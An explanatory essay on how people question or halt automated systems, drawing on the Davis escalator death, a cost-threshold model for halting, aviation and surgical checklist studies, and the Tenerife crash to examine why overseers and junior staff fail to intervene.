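# Checklists, challenges and stop rules: how people question or halt automated systems

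## What it means to question or halt an automated system

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person can watch the system, check what it does and step in when something goes wrong. Aviation, medicine and heavy industry have long depended on such oversight, and the European Union's AI Act now requires it for high-risk artificial intelligence. Stepping in ranges from asking a program to recheck a figure to cutting the power. Both require working equipment and a person who uses it.

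Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, near Boston. The steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. The escalator had a working stop button, but nobody used it for more than twenty minutes. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), draws on surveillance video and press reports to describe riders passing the marked button on the parallel staircase until an employee of the transit authority (the MBTA) stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about twelve people walked past before anyone called 911, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. Perez puts the call at about twenty minutes.

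Indifference explains only part of this. Two riders pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on, so at least some of the people there saw a man in trouble and tried something. They didn't try the button. Hoodline's *MBTA Chief Reacts After Davis Square Escalator Death* (2026), a local news page marked as AI-assisted, offers the "bystander effect": people who are unsure whether they are looking at an emergency assume that someone else will handle it. That may be right, but it is a guess about strangers on a video, and Perez cites research by Richard Philpot and colleagues that found at least one bystander intervening in nine of ten public conflicts. (A street fight is a good deal easier to read than a man lying at the foot of an escalator before dawn, so the figure carries over only loosely.)

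After the death, the MBTA ran a campaign reminding riders that they could press the stop button. On July 31 the same escalator caught a second rider's clothing, and this time, Perez reports, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Axios (2026) credits a bystander. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) gives the MBTA's account, in which the person just ahead of the rider pressed the button and the rider injured a hand. Two accidents are too few to tell whether the campaign helped, and in the second a person happened to be standing right there. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) sensibly advises riders to look for the buttons as they approach the escalator, before they need one.

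### Challenge, override and halt

The riders at Davis had no duty to watch the escalator, unlike an overseer, who is charged with watching an automated system and stepping in when needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Its warning that having an overseer present does not make the oversight reliable fits Davis rather well.

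An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing files. If an agent gets a file name wrong, it may delete the wrong file, whereas a chatbot that made the same mistake would only misinform its user. The person who gives an agent its task is often also its only overseer, and has to judge whether each step the agent proposes is safe while pursuing their own goal.

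An overseer can do three things that are easy to confuse, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. A hospital ward uses a program that sets the rate of a blood-thinning drug from each patient's weight. A nurse notices that the rate for a man of about 70 kilograms is more than double what she expects. A new admission form records weight in pounds, and the program has read his 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, but she can't see this.

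She can **challenge** the rate, which means demanding that a person or system justify or recheck an action before it continues. The pump waits, and if the answer satisfies her, the dose goes ahead unchanged. She can **override** the rate by replacing the program's output with her own, in this case by typing in the correct rate for this man. Or she can **halt** the program, which means stopping a system or activity that is under way, so that no one receives a dose from it until someone has found the fault.

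These actions differ in scope. The override protects one patient but leaves the program running, so the next person to arrive with the new form gets a double dose. It also hides the fault, because the man's chart now shows a reasonable number. The halt stops the wrong doses but also every correct one, and patients who need a blood thinner are not safe without it. A halt therefore needs a *safe state*, a condition in which staff can leave the halted system without causing harm. Here, that might mean pumps running at the last rate a pharmacist confirmed, with nurses assigned to check them.

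The challenge looks like the gentlest choice and is often the best one, but its value depends a good deal on who or what answers it. If the nurse asks the program to recalculate, it will multiply by 154 again and return the same rate, and she may become more confident in it. A pharmacist who walks over and looks at the patient has information the program lacks.

### Four questions about any stop

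Perez argues that a stop button is only a device and that institutions have to arrange how a system is stopped. He divides this arrangement into four questions.

*What can be stopped?* This question covers where in the system a halt can take effect, how fast, and what damage it may do. An escalator stops as a whole and at once. An abrupt stop can injure riders, so for ordinary halts engineers use a "glide stop" that slows the steps gradually. On the ward, the nurse might be able to stop one pump or the whole program, which are very different acts.

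Who may stop an automated system depends on the system. Anyone present may stop an escalator, but under London's railway byelaws, people can be fined for setting off an emergency system without reasonable cause. A nurse can presumably pause her own patient's pump, but she may have to telephone someone else to have the program switched off for the whole ward.

The danger at Davis was in plain sight. On the ward, the only sign of danger is one odd number, so the hospital would have to decide whether one is enough evidence to act on or whether it takes three.

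Anyone can recognize a man caught in an escalator without training, but people with different knowledge may disagree about whether a patient's treatment is going wrong. If a pharmacist approves the rate at which a drug is given and the nurse still thinks the patient looks wrong, someone must have decided beforehand whether the nurse's view is enough to delay the dose.

The law on artificial intelligence has mostly dealt with the device used to stop a system. The EU's AI Act requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and Perez objects that this wording leaves the other questions about stopping a system open. He expects all these questions to get harder for AI agents, because the developer, the company that deploys the agent and the operator of the underlying computers can each stop only part of it.

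His framework seems right as an account of what makes a halt *possible*. Davis is a problem for using it to explain more than that, since all four answers there were as favorable as they could be. The problem also extends beyond untrained passers-by. Perez lists the unstable approach, in which an aircraft comes in to land outside the limits for a safe landing. The rules require the pilots to break off and go around, but he cites a Flight Safety Foundation report that found they do so in only about 3% of cases. Pilots have the controls, the authority, a written rule and the expertise, so whatever stops them from going around must lie in how the choice looks to them in the cockpit.

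### When a halt is worth its cost

A small piece of decision theory helps here. Suppose that halting costs *c*, that the harm, if it comes, costs *L*, and that the overseer thinks it will come with probability *p* unless someone halts the system. Suppose also that a halt prevents the harm completely. Then halting costs *c* for certain, and carrying on costs *pL* on average. Halting is the cheaper course when

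*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

If a halt costs $10,000 and a disaster would cost $1,000,000, the threshold for halting is a 1% chance of disaster (10,000 / 1,000,000). An overseer who thinks the chance is 2% should halt, because carrying on would cost $20,000 on average.

People find it hard to accept that nearly all of this overseer's halts will turn out to be unnecessary. At a 2% chance of harm, 98 of every 100 halts are false alarms, but the policy is still good because the 100 halts together cost 1,000,000 and prevent two harms worth 2,000,000. Judging overseers by how often their halts turned out to be necessary will teach them to wait far too long.

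False alarms can do harm, and it is reasonable for institutions to worry about them. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicizing its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. In the terms of the rule, the authority had considered *c* carefully but given too little weight to *L*.

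So far the sum counts everybody's costs. The overseer may be doing a different one. Let *k* be the part of the cost of a halt that lands on her personally, as embarrassment, paperwork or an irritated supervisor, and let *s* be the fraction of the harm that she would feel as her own loss. If she weighs only these, she halts when

*p* > *k* / (*sL*).

If she bears 500 of the 10,000 and one thousandth of the harm, or 1,000, her threshold is 500 / 1,000, or 50%. When the risk is between 1% and 50%, everyone else would want her to act, but she would expect to lose more by acting than by doing nothing.

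| Whose costs count | Cost of halting | Cost of the harm | Halt when *p* exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| The overseer's own | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| The same, with twice the paperwork | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% (never) |
| The same, with almost no paperwork | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| The overseer's own, if she expects heavy blame for the harm | 500 | 25,000 | 2% |

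Her threshold for halting is fifty times too high because her share of the cost of halting (5%) is fifty times her share of the harm (0.1%). If she bore 5% of both, her stake would still be small, but she would halt at exactly 1%, the correct threshold.

This example is only an illustration. Its figures were invented for easy arithmetic, and the 50% is not an estimate of how real overseers behave. Most nurses care about their patients for reasons unrelated to blame, which makes *s* larger than it would be if blame were their only concern. The rule also explains Davis poorly. A passing rider faced no paperwork, and the inconvenience of pressing the button was tiny next to a man's life, so any rider who weighed the two would have pressed it. More likely, the rider never weighed them, because he or she hadn't grasped what was happening or never thought of the button.

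### What a procedure can change

The rule is more useful as a list of places where a procedure could make a difference.

People have to notice that something may be wrong before they question or halt a system. Suppose one drug rate in a thousand is wrong. A nurse who sees nothing unusual puts the risk at 0.1%, below even the 1% threshold, and lets the dose run. Now suppose a sign, such as a rate far from yesterday's, accompanies 90% of the wrong rates and 2% of the right ones. Out of 100,000 rates, 100 are wrong and 90 of those carry the sign, while 99,900 are right and 1,998 of those carry it. A nurse who notices the sign should therefore put the risk at 90 in 2,088, or about 4.3%. That is high enough to justify a halt on everyone's behalf, but far too low for the overseer whose private threshold is 50%.

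The hospital could get her to speak up in two ways. It could find a clearer sign. If the sign appeared with only 0.05% of the right rates, the chance that a flagged rate was wrong would rise to about 64%, and she would act even at her own inflated threshold. Or the hospital could keep the vague sign and reduce the burden of speaking up from 500 to 20, which would lower her threshold to 2%. A *trigger*, a sign fixed in advance that calls for a challenge or a halt, may do a little of both, because she knows what to look for and can point to the rule if the alarm proves false.

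The threshold also depends on how effective the halt is. If stopping the system prevents only half the harm, the threshold doubles, from 1% to 2%, because stopping has the same downside but half the benefit. Delay also raises the threshold. By the time the employee stopped the escalator at Davis, much less harm was left to prevent.

A challenge changes the calculation in a different way, because it costs little. Suppose that a recheck costs 100 and that the nurse halts the system only if the recheck finds a fault. Asking first is then better than doing nothing once the risk passes about 0.01%, and better than halting immediately until the risk reaches 99%. It is therefore the best choice at almost any level of risk, provided that the answer is correct and arrives before the harm does. The first condition fails on the ward if the program rechecks itself, and the second fails when a man is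 caught in an escalator.

Aviation, medicine and industry have built procedures around most of these points, usually with people in mind. A checklist, a short written list of items that someone must confirm at a fixed point in the work, helps people notice problems. Set phrases for objecting to a superior make it easier to speak up. A standing right to halt the work without asking permission does the same, and saves time. The argument for applying these procedures to machines is that they let a junior stop a senior by making warning signs plain and objections easy. If a person watching a machine keeps silent for the same reasons a junior does, the same procedures should let that person stop the machine.

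We need to test whether the reasons are the same. A first officer who thinks the captain is making a mistake but says nothing has a high *p*, because the doubt is there, and a high *k*, because the difference in rank (the authority gradient) makes the doubt hard to voice. A person watching a program may have no doubt, having relied on its output instead of making the checks that would have raised one. This is the core of what researchers call automation bias. Making it easier to object doesn't help this person, because they have no objection to raise.

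## Checklists in aviation and medicine

A checklist could in principle help both the first officer who keeps a doubt to himself and the operator who has no doubt because she never looked. It directs attention to a particular item at a particular moment, which guards against forgetting. It can also give junior staff a scripted reason to interrupt. A nurse can ask a surgeon whether the patient has had antibiotics by reading out the next line, without accusing anyone. People who recommend checklists tend to credit them with both effects, but a list could easily have one without the other.

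### How a checklist works

Aviation checklists are usually traced to a flight on October 30, 1935, at Wright Field in Ohio. The crew of Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, forgot to release the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. The plane climbed too steeply, stalled and crashed, killing two men. Army pilots responded by writing short lists of things to confirm at each stage of a flight. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA, cite earlier US Air Service checklists, from 1920, that carried the advice "do not trust any altitude instrument".

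Pilots run a checklist in one of two main ways. With a *do-list*, one pilot reads an item and the other carries it out and announces the result before they move to the next. If an interruption makes the reader skip an item, neither pilot carries it out, and no later item checks for it.

In the *challenge-response* method, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory, moving across the panels in a practiced order, and then take out the checklist card. One pilot reads "flaps", both look at the flap setting, and the other says what it is. This method has two safeguards, because the crew checks the work after doing it and two people take part in the check. A do-list has only the second. Most of the airlines that Degani and Wiener describe preferred challenge-response or a mixture of the two methods.

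A cockpit "challenge" is milder than a demand that someone justify a suspicious action, because one pilot reads "flaps" on every flight, whether or not anything looks wrong. Like such a demand, though, it pauses the work, because the takeoff waits until someone has rechecked the flaps.

The failure rates of the two safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a crew forgets to set the flaps once in 1,000 flights, and a careful check misses a wrong setting once in 100. Wrong flaps then get through once in 100,000 flights. But if pilot B answers from memory of what the setting should be, the check misses nearly every wrong setting, even though the spoken words are the same, and wrong flaps get through about once in 1,000 flights.

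A checklist also depends on someone remembering to start it. Pilots often rely on a cue, such as the doors closing or the aircraft starting to move. On Northwest Flight 255, which crashed after takeoff from Detroit in 1987, the crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed. Northwest pilots normally ran the taxi checklist within a minute or two of starting to move. New weather information and a runway change kept this crew busy, and by the time they were free, the aircraft had passed the places that usually served as cues. A *fixed pause* addresses this problem by tying the checklist to a step that nobody can overlook. In surgery, for example, the whole team stops before the first cut and goes through the list together.

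### What crews do with the card

Degani and Wiener studied how pilots used checklists on ordinary days. They observed 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline from the spare cockpit seat, without telling the crews exactly what they were studying, and interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines.

At night, some pilots pulled the card from its slot but ran the checklist without turning on a light. Others touched the card and recited the items while it was still in place. The pilot reading the items sometimes kept his eyes on the card instead of looking at the controls, and the pilot answering often gave the correct reply the instant he heard the item. Some crews read several items at once and got several answers back. Others used the checklist as a do-list, setting switches as they read, which left the settings unchecked.

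Degani and Wiener give few counts, so it is hard to know how common these habits were, but they say more about where the habits come from. Many of the pilots they interviewed had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position, "seen" it in the right one and answered accordingly. They had made the same check hundreds of times, and the control had always been in the right position before. Some pilots called the result a "sing-song".

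In 1988, Delta Flight 1141 crashed just after takeoff from Dallas-Fort Worth, again without its flaps or slats extended. The cockpit recorder had captured the second officer reading "flaps" and the first officer giving the correct reply. Investigators measured less than one second between the two, which left little time to look at anything. This is *ritual completion*, in which people say or tick every item without making the checks. It is hard to detect afterwards because it leaves the same record as a real check.

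Long lists probably make it worse. Pilots on short routes may run their checklists up to ten times a day, and one airline's lists for engine start, taxi and takeoff had 81 items. Length also matters for a purely statistical reason. If a reader misses each item with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of missing at least one of *n* items is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear power plants that put the chance of missing any one item at 1 in 100 on a list without a way to tick items off, and at 3 in 1,000 on a list with one. At those rates, the chance of missing at least one item on a 76-item list, the longest they mention for a single stage of flight, is about 53% without ticking and 20% with it. On a 13-item list, it is 12% even without ticking. Between engine start and takeoff on the Boeing 757, one airline used 13 items and another used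 50.

Short checklists also have a problem, because people memorize them and don't pick up the card. Degani observed six 757 crews at an airline with a very short checklist, and two of the crews skipped the in-flight checklists for an entire leg. In both cases the first officer was flying and the captain was supposed to be monitoring, and neither first officer commented on the omission.

These two flights suggest that a script is not enough to make a junior crew member speak up. Company procedure required the list, which gave the first officers a good excuse to speak. The first officer on Northwest 255 had an even better one. When the captain failed to call for three checklists, the airline's rules required the first officer to ask whether he was ready, but he didn't ask. It isn't clear, though, that rank kept any of these men quiet. The 757 crews were on a short final leg at the end of the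 day, and the first officers may have agreed that the list could wait. Degani and Wiener point out that crews who get on very well can also stop checking each other, out of confidence or a wish to avoid friction.

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, supply the counts that the earlier study lacks. Ben Berman, an airline pilot himself, observed 60 flights at three airlines and wrote down every departure from written procedure, however trivial. He recorded 194 in the use of checklists, or 3.2 per flight. The two commonest kinds, which made up nearly half of the total, were using a confirming list as a do-list and answering without looking. (A single observer can only judge where a pilot is looking from the direction of his head.)

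One of the airlines had 197 items on its checklists, each of which a crew could get wrong in several ways, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews made mistakes in well under 1% of their opportunities to err. They were disturbed by how seldom anyone corrected a lapse. Crews caught 14% of the checklist deviations. They caught 32 of the 62 cases in which someone had set up an aircraft system wrongly, but only one of the 48 in which they had used a list meant for confirming completed steps as a list of steps to carry out. Crews seem to be fairly good at noticing that the aircraft is in the wrong state, but very poor at objecting when a colleague weakens a safeguard and nothing goes wrong.

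When monitoring, captains caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations and first officers caught 12.1%. Dismukes and Berman conclude that airlines should encourage first officers to challenge, and airlines do teach set ways to speak up, which the next section describes. But captains usually have more experience, so part of the gap may exist because they notice more, not because they speak more freely. The two explanations call for different remedies, and an observer in the spare seat can't easily tell whether a first officer missed an error or saw it and said nothing.

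Checklists clearly guard against forgetting some of the time. In one report to NASA's confidential reporting system, a crew had set the flaps to 5 degrees when they needed 15, missed the error on the first pass through the list, and found it on review before calling the list complete. It is harder to establish how often this happens. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, looked at 27 major US airline accidents from 1987 to 2001 that investigators blamed mainly on the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist failed to catch it. Such a count leaves out every flight on which the checklist worked, because a crew that finds and corrects a wrong flap setting goes on to fly without incident.

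### Central lines in Michigan

Outcomes in medicine are frequent enough to count, which is mostly not the case in aviation. Intensive care units deliver drugs and fluids through central lines, which are tubes that end in or near the heart. If bacteria get in along the tube, the patient can develop a bloodstream infection. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, estimated that these infections might be killing up to 28,000 intensive care patients a year in the United States.

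Their program in Michigan promoted five practices that already had good evidence behind them:

- washing hands
- covering the patient and the clinician with full sterile barriers during insertion
- cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine
- avoiding the femoral vein in the groin where possible
- removing lines the patient no longer needs

Staff used a checklist to confirm that whoever inserted a line followed the practices. If that person skipped a step and there was no emergency, someone stopped the procedure. Accounts of the program usually give this authority to the nurse, which is the main reason people cite Michigan as a case of a junior stopping a senior. In the 2006 paper, however, Pronovost and colleagues write that providers "were stopped", without specifying who stopped them or how often.

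The study covered 103 intensive care units with about 85% of the intensive care beds in Michigan. It measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where a catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day. The median rate fell from 2.7 before the program to zero within three months and stayed there for the rest of the 18-month follow-up. The mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4.

The median infection rate can be zero while patients continue to get infections, because a typical unit had only about 500 catheter-days in three months. A unit with a true rate of 1 infection per 1,000 catheter-days would average half an infection per quarter and record none in about 61% of quarters (*e*^−0.5). The statistical model is a better guide to the effect, which was still very large. It put the infection rate after 16 to 18 months at 66% below the starting rate (95% confidence interval 50% to 77%).

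Pronovost and colleagues had no control group to test whether the program caused the drop in infections, because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. Almost half the units (48 of 103) supplied no data from before the program, mostly because they had started straight away. Still, there are good reasons to believe that most of the improvement was real. Infection specialists from outside the intensive care teams supplied the counts. Units began at different times, the rates continued to fall the longer a unit had been in the program, and the researchers knew of no similar drop outside Michigan. The fall was even larger among 53 units with continuous data from the beginning. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the federal body that provided most of the funding, later summarized a follow-up in which the lower rates had lasted another 18 months.

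It is much harder to tell which part of the program produced the result, because each unit also introduced a daily goals sheet to improve communication, measures against pneumonia in ventilated patients, and a wider program to improve its safety culture. Each unit appointed at least one doctor and one nurse as team leaders, whom the researchers coached by telephone every other week. Staff put the supplies for inserting a line on a single cart, discussed every day whether lines could come out, and received regular reports of their own infection numbers.

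When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their kits for inserting central lines. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 56 of the hospitals did. If a hospital has no chlorhexidine, a doctor can't use it, even if he remembers the step or a nurse interrupts him. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from supplying chlorhexidine, rather than from reminding doctors of steps or having nurses challenge them.

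The study can't separate the two functions either, because the researchers couldn't afford to observe the insertions and so never measured how well staff followed the list. A count of how often nurses stopped doctors would have helped, but it would need careful interpretation. If doctors wash their hands because they know the nurse will otherwise stop them, the authority is working even though the count is zero. The Michigan study is good evidence for a package that included a checklist and the power to stop, but weak evidence for the power to stop alone.

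### Three pauses in the operating room

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist comes closest to building both functions into one procedure. It has 19 items, divided among three pauses.

The first pause, *sign in*, takes place before anesthesia. Staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation, the site and consent, with the patient if possible. They check that someone has marked the site, that the anesthesia equipment and drugs are ready, and that the device measuring blood oxygen works. They also go over allergies, any difficulty keeping the airway open, and the risk of heavy bleeding.

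*Time out* comes just before the first cut and involves everyone in the room. People introduce themselves by name and role. The surgeon, the anesthetist and the nurse confirm aloud the patient's identity and the procedure, then each has a turn to raise concerns. The team confirms that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the relevant scans are on display.

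At *sign out*, before the patient leaves the room, the nurse confirms the name of the operation for the record, the counts of instruments, sponges and needles, and the labels on any specimens. The team notes equipment problems and discusses what to watch for during recovery.

The surgical checklist includes a sponge count because people forget sponges. It includes introductions on the theory that a nurse who has already told the room her name and her concerns will find it easier to speak up an hour later. Introductions may be useful partly because operating teams change so often. Dismukes and Berman found that airline crews on their first flight together made substantially more deviations than other crews, so getting strangers to talk early could help.

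In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tried the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania, and compared patients treated before and after its introduction. They designed the program to improve both communication within the team and the consistency of care, so they didn't test one function against the other. According to Psych Safety's summary of the trial, which has the same title, 1.5% of the 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced died and 11.0% had a major complication. Of the 3,955 treated afterwards, 0.8% died and 7.0% had a major complication.

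Hospitals around the world adopted the list quickly. Ontario encouraged all its hospitals to use it, giving researchers a natural experiment in ordinary conditions. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked every acute care hospital in the province when it had started using a checklist. They used administrative health records to compare the three months before that date with the three months after. The sample covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all*. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the risk of death was 0.71% before the checklist was introduced and did not change significantly afterwards. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* reports that the complication rate barely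 changed.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, no significant change |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

"No significant change" can mean that nothing happened or that the study was too small to see it, so it helps to work out roughly what this one could have seen. At 0.71%, the Ontario hospitals would have had about 776 deaths in the earlier period and should have expected about 755 in the later one. Chance alone would make the difference between two such counts vary with a standard deviation of about 39. A fall as large as the one in the eight-hospital trial, 47%, would have meant around 350 fewer deaths, and nobody could have missed that. A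 fall of 10% would have meant about 75 fewer, which is just under two standard deviations and could easily pass for noise. Ontario therefore rules out a repeat of the original result fairly decisively, but not a modest benefit. (A 5% reduction in surgical deaths would still be well worth a few minutes per operation.)

### Why the two studies disagree

The first study may have overstated the effect. It compared each hospital with its own past and had no comparison hospitals, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that improved during that year. It also recorded few deaths. The percentages correspond to about 56 before the checklist and 32 after, so the main result depends on about two dozen patients. However, according to Psych Safety's summary, the finding held up when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and when they analyzed richer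 and poorer sites separately. This makes it harder to dismiss the result as one that occurs only in hospitals with a lot of room to improve.

The Ontario study has weaknesses too. It used administrative records, which include only the complications that somebody coded, and this may be one reason its complication rate was so much lower to begin with. Three months may also be too short for a team to change how it talks. A critique published by Longwoods, a Canadian health publisher, objected to the method and the conclusions, and warned that the paper could do patients a disservice. One of the critique's writers had helped hospitals in every province introduce the checklist, so he knew a good deal about how the introduction had gone but also had a stake in whether the checklist worked.

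The most relevant explanation here is that Ontario's teams had the checklist but didn't really use it. The surgeon and patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario paper, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports his remarks. As the title indicates, he doubted that hospitals reporting perfect compliance had achieved it. If someone ticks all 19 boxes at the end of an operation, the hospital can record full compliance even if nobody paused to go through them.

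This explanation is plausible given what pilots do with their cards, but if every bad result is blamed on the staff, no study could ever show that the checklist doesn't work. The explanation can be tested, though. Suppose a checklist cuts deaths by 47% when a team uses it properly and has no effect otherwise. If half of Ontario's teams had used it properly, deaths would have fallen by about 23%, which the study would easily have detected. If only a fifth had, deaths would have fallen by about 9%, which the study could have missed. So if the original effect was real at full size, poor use can explain the Ontario result only if around four teams in five weren't using the checklist properly. That is possible, and observers in operating rooms could check it.

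Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, later described the choice as "Overpromised or Underdelivered?" Both were probably true to some extent. The distinction matters less than it seems for hospital managers and regulators, because they can only require a checklist, not make people use it thoughtfully, and the Ontario results measure the effect of requiring it.

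Patient Safety Solutions describes a long-running debate about whether the early gains came from the checklist itself or from a change in culture that arrived with it. A trial could test this by giving some hospitals a list that one person completes silently, and others the same list read aloud by a nurse who is allowed to stop the operation. If the silent list did just as well, the benefit would come from remembering, whereas if only the spoken list helped, it would come from people talking and interrupting. Neither Haynes nor Urbach set out to make that comparison, so their results can't settle which explanation is right.

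I find the case for checklists as a memory aid stronger than the case for them as permission for juniors to interrupt. The mechanism is simple, some accidents began with a forgotten item, and there are examples of crews catching such items in time. The case for permission depends on packages like Michigan's, which changed too many things at once, and observations from cockpits count somewhat against it. My reading would be different if either study had measured how often juniors interrupted.

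### Making a check harder to fake

A checklist fails even as a memory aid if people recite the replies without looking. Several of Degani and Wiener's recommendations are meant to make reciting harder than looking. The simplest is that pilots reply with the actual value wherever there is one, as in "altimeters 30.10". One crew answered "checked and set" to the airspeed item while the landing speeds were still in the window, and noticed only as the aircraft accelerated down the runway. If the procedure had required them to read out the number, they would have had to find it first. Degani and Wiener also suggest that pilots touch each control as they check it, because this directs their eyes to it.

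Airlines often put the flaps near the end of the taxi checklist so that pilots would check them close to takeoff, but at that point the crew is also talking to the tower, watching for other aircraft and perhaps starting another engine. Degani and Wiener recommend putting critical items first and finishing the list near the gate, where the crew has time to find and correct a mistake. Just before takeoff, the crew would repeat one or two items, such as the flaps, that could cause a fatal accident if missed. Degani and Wiener oppose adding much else. Managers tend to respond to each new error by adding an item, and each trivial item makes the whole list seem less important to the crew.

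Electronic checklists can keep track of skipped items, and some can sense whether a switch is in the right position. But crews may trust them too much, and the section on automation bias describes an experiment in which an electronic checklist gave pilots wrong advice. People who use checklists to review AI output can also recite the items without checking them. Those checklists are covered with the other procedures for questioning machines.

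A checklist's wording and layout make no difference if the crew doesn't use it. Degani and Wiener accept that nobody can force a captain to use a checklist. Only the first officer is in a position to object at the time, and has to do so without a script.

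## Status, and how juniors are taught to challenge seniors

A first officer who asks the captain to run the checklist is correcting a superior. This is hard because of the *authority gradient* between them, which includes differences in perceived expertise as well as rank. Pilots call the gradient steep when a captain dominates a quiet first officer, and flat when the two talk as equals.

Formal rank explains some of juniors' reluctance to challenge seniors. The law makes the captain responsible for the flight, so a first officer may feel the decision isn't his to question. He may also think the captain knows better. This is a different obstacle because it affects what he believes as well as what he dares to say.

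Juniors can have good reason to fear punishment for challenging a senior. Albright (2025) retells a story from Robert Gandt's book *Skygods* about Jim Wood, a new Pan American first officer in 1971. On the approach to Honolulu, Wood's captain did not call for the landing gear at 1,500 feet, or at 1,000. Wood said nothing until 600 feet, when he asked whether the captain wanted the gear down. Three days later, the chief pilot asked Wood whether he wanted to keep his job and told him to keep his mouth shut. Later that year, the captain crashed a cargo jet short of the runway at Guam, killing all four people aboard.

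Courtesy also keeps people from speaking plainly. Before an Air Florida jet crashed in Washington in 1982, the first officer warned the captain several times, once saying "that don't seem right, does it?" Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998) use the case in *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* to show how a junior can hedge a warning so much that the senior can easily ignore it.

The last source of status is the role assigned for the task. On each flight one pilot flies and the other monitors, and they usually swap on the next flight. A monitoring first officer has a duty to point out the captain's errors, but the captain has the controls.

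In the halting rule, fear and courtesy raise *k*, the personal downside for the junior, while belief in the senior's expertise lowers *p*, because it leads the junior to dismiss his own doubt.

### Tenerife, 1977

On March 27, 1977, a bomb closed the airport at Las Palmas in the Canary Islands, and many flights diverted to Los Rodeos on neighboring Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, had to taxi along the runway. The KLM jet went to the far end and turned around to take off. The Pan Am jet was still on the runway, its crew looking for their exit, and low cloud hid both planes from the tower.

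The KLM crew were Captain Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, First Officer Klaas Meurs and Flight Engineer Willem Schreuder, according to NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes*. The captain was KLM's chief flight instructor. He had 11,700 flight hours and Meurs had 9,200, but only 95 of Meurs's were on the 747, according to *Tenerife airport disaster* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The captain was also in a hurry. Under a new Dutch law, he could face fines, prison or the loss of his license if his crew exceeded its duty hours.

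A crew needs two permissions before take-off. The route clearance sets the route they will fly after take-off, and the take-off clearance allows them to leave. *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, includes a transcript in which Meurs objects at 17:05:41, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance." The captain answered that he knew, and told him to ask for it.

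The tower then gave the route clearance. At 17:06:11, while Meurs was still reading it back, the captain released the brakes. Meurs ended with "we're now at take-off", which the controller took to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting. The tower told KLM to stand by just as Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and the two transmissions produced a whistle that made both hard to hear in the KLM cockpit. The KLM crew could hear the next exchange, in which the tower asked Pan Am to report when it had left the runway and Pan Am said that it would.

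At 17:06:32 Schreuder asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain hadn't understood, so Schreuder asked again, "Is he not clear, that Pan American?" The captain said, "Oh, yes." Nobody in the cockpit objected again, and at 17:06:47 the two aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

The *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) lists the captain's emphatic answer among the four failings that made up the fundamental cause of the crash. The Spanish investigators thought his prestige may have kept the other two crew members quiet, because they would have found it hard to imagine such an expert making so large an error.

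This fits Schreuder, the engineer, who had a doubt, voiced it twice and dropped it. Whether it fits Meurs is less certain. He had stopped the captain less than a minute earlier, so he could object, and he may not have had a second doubt to voice. A report by the US pilots' union, quoted in Bestref's *Thảm họa sân bay Tenerife*, pointed out that worsening visibility demanded much of both pilots' attention. The Museum of Flight's *The World's Worst Aircraft Disaster* describes both pilots opposing Schreuder, with Meurs and the captain answering him in unison, but the FAA transcript attributes the answer to the captain alone.

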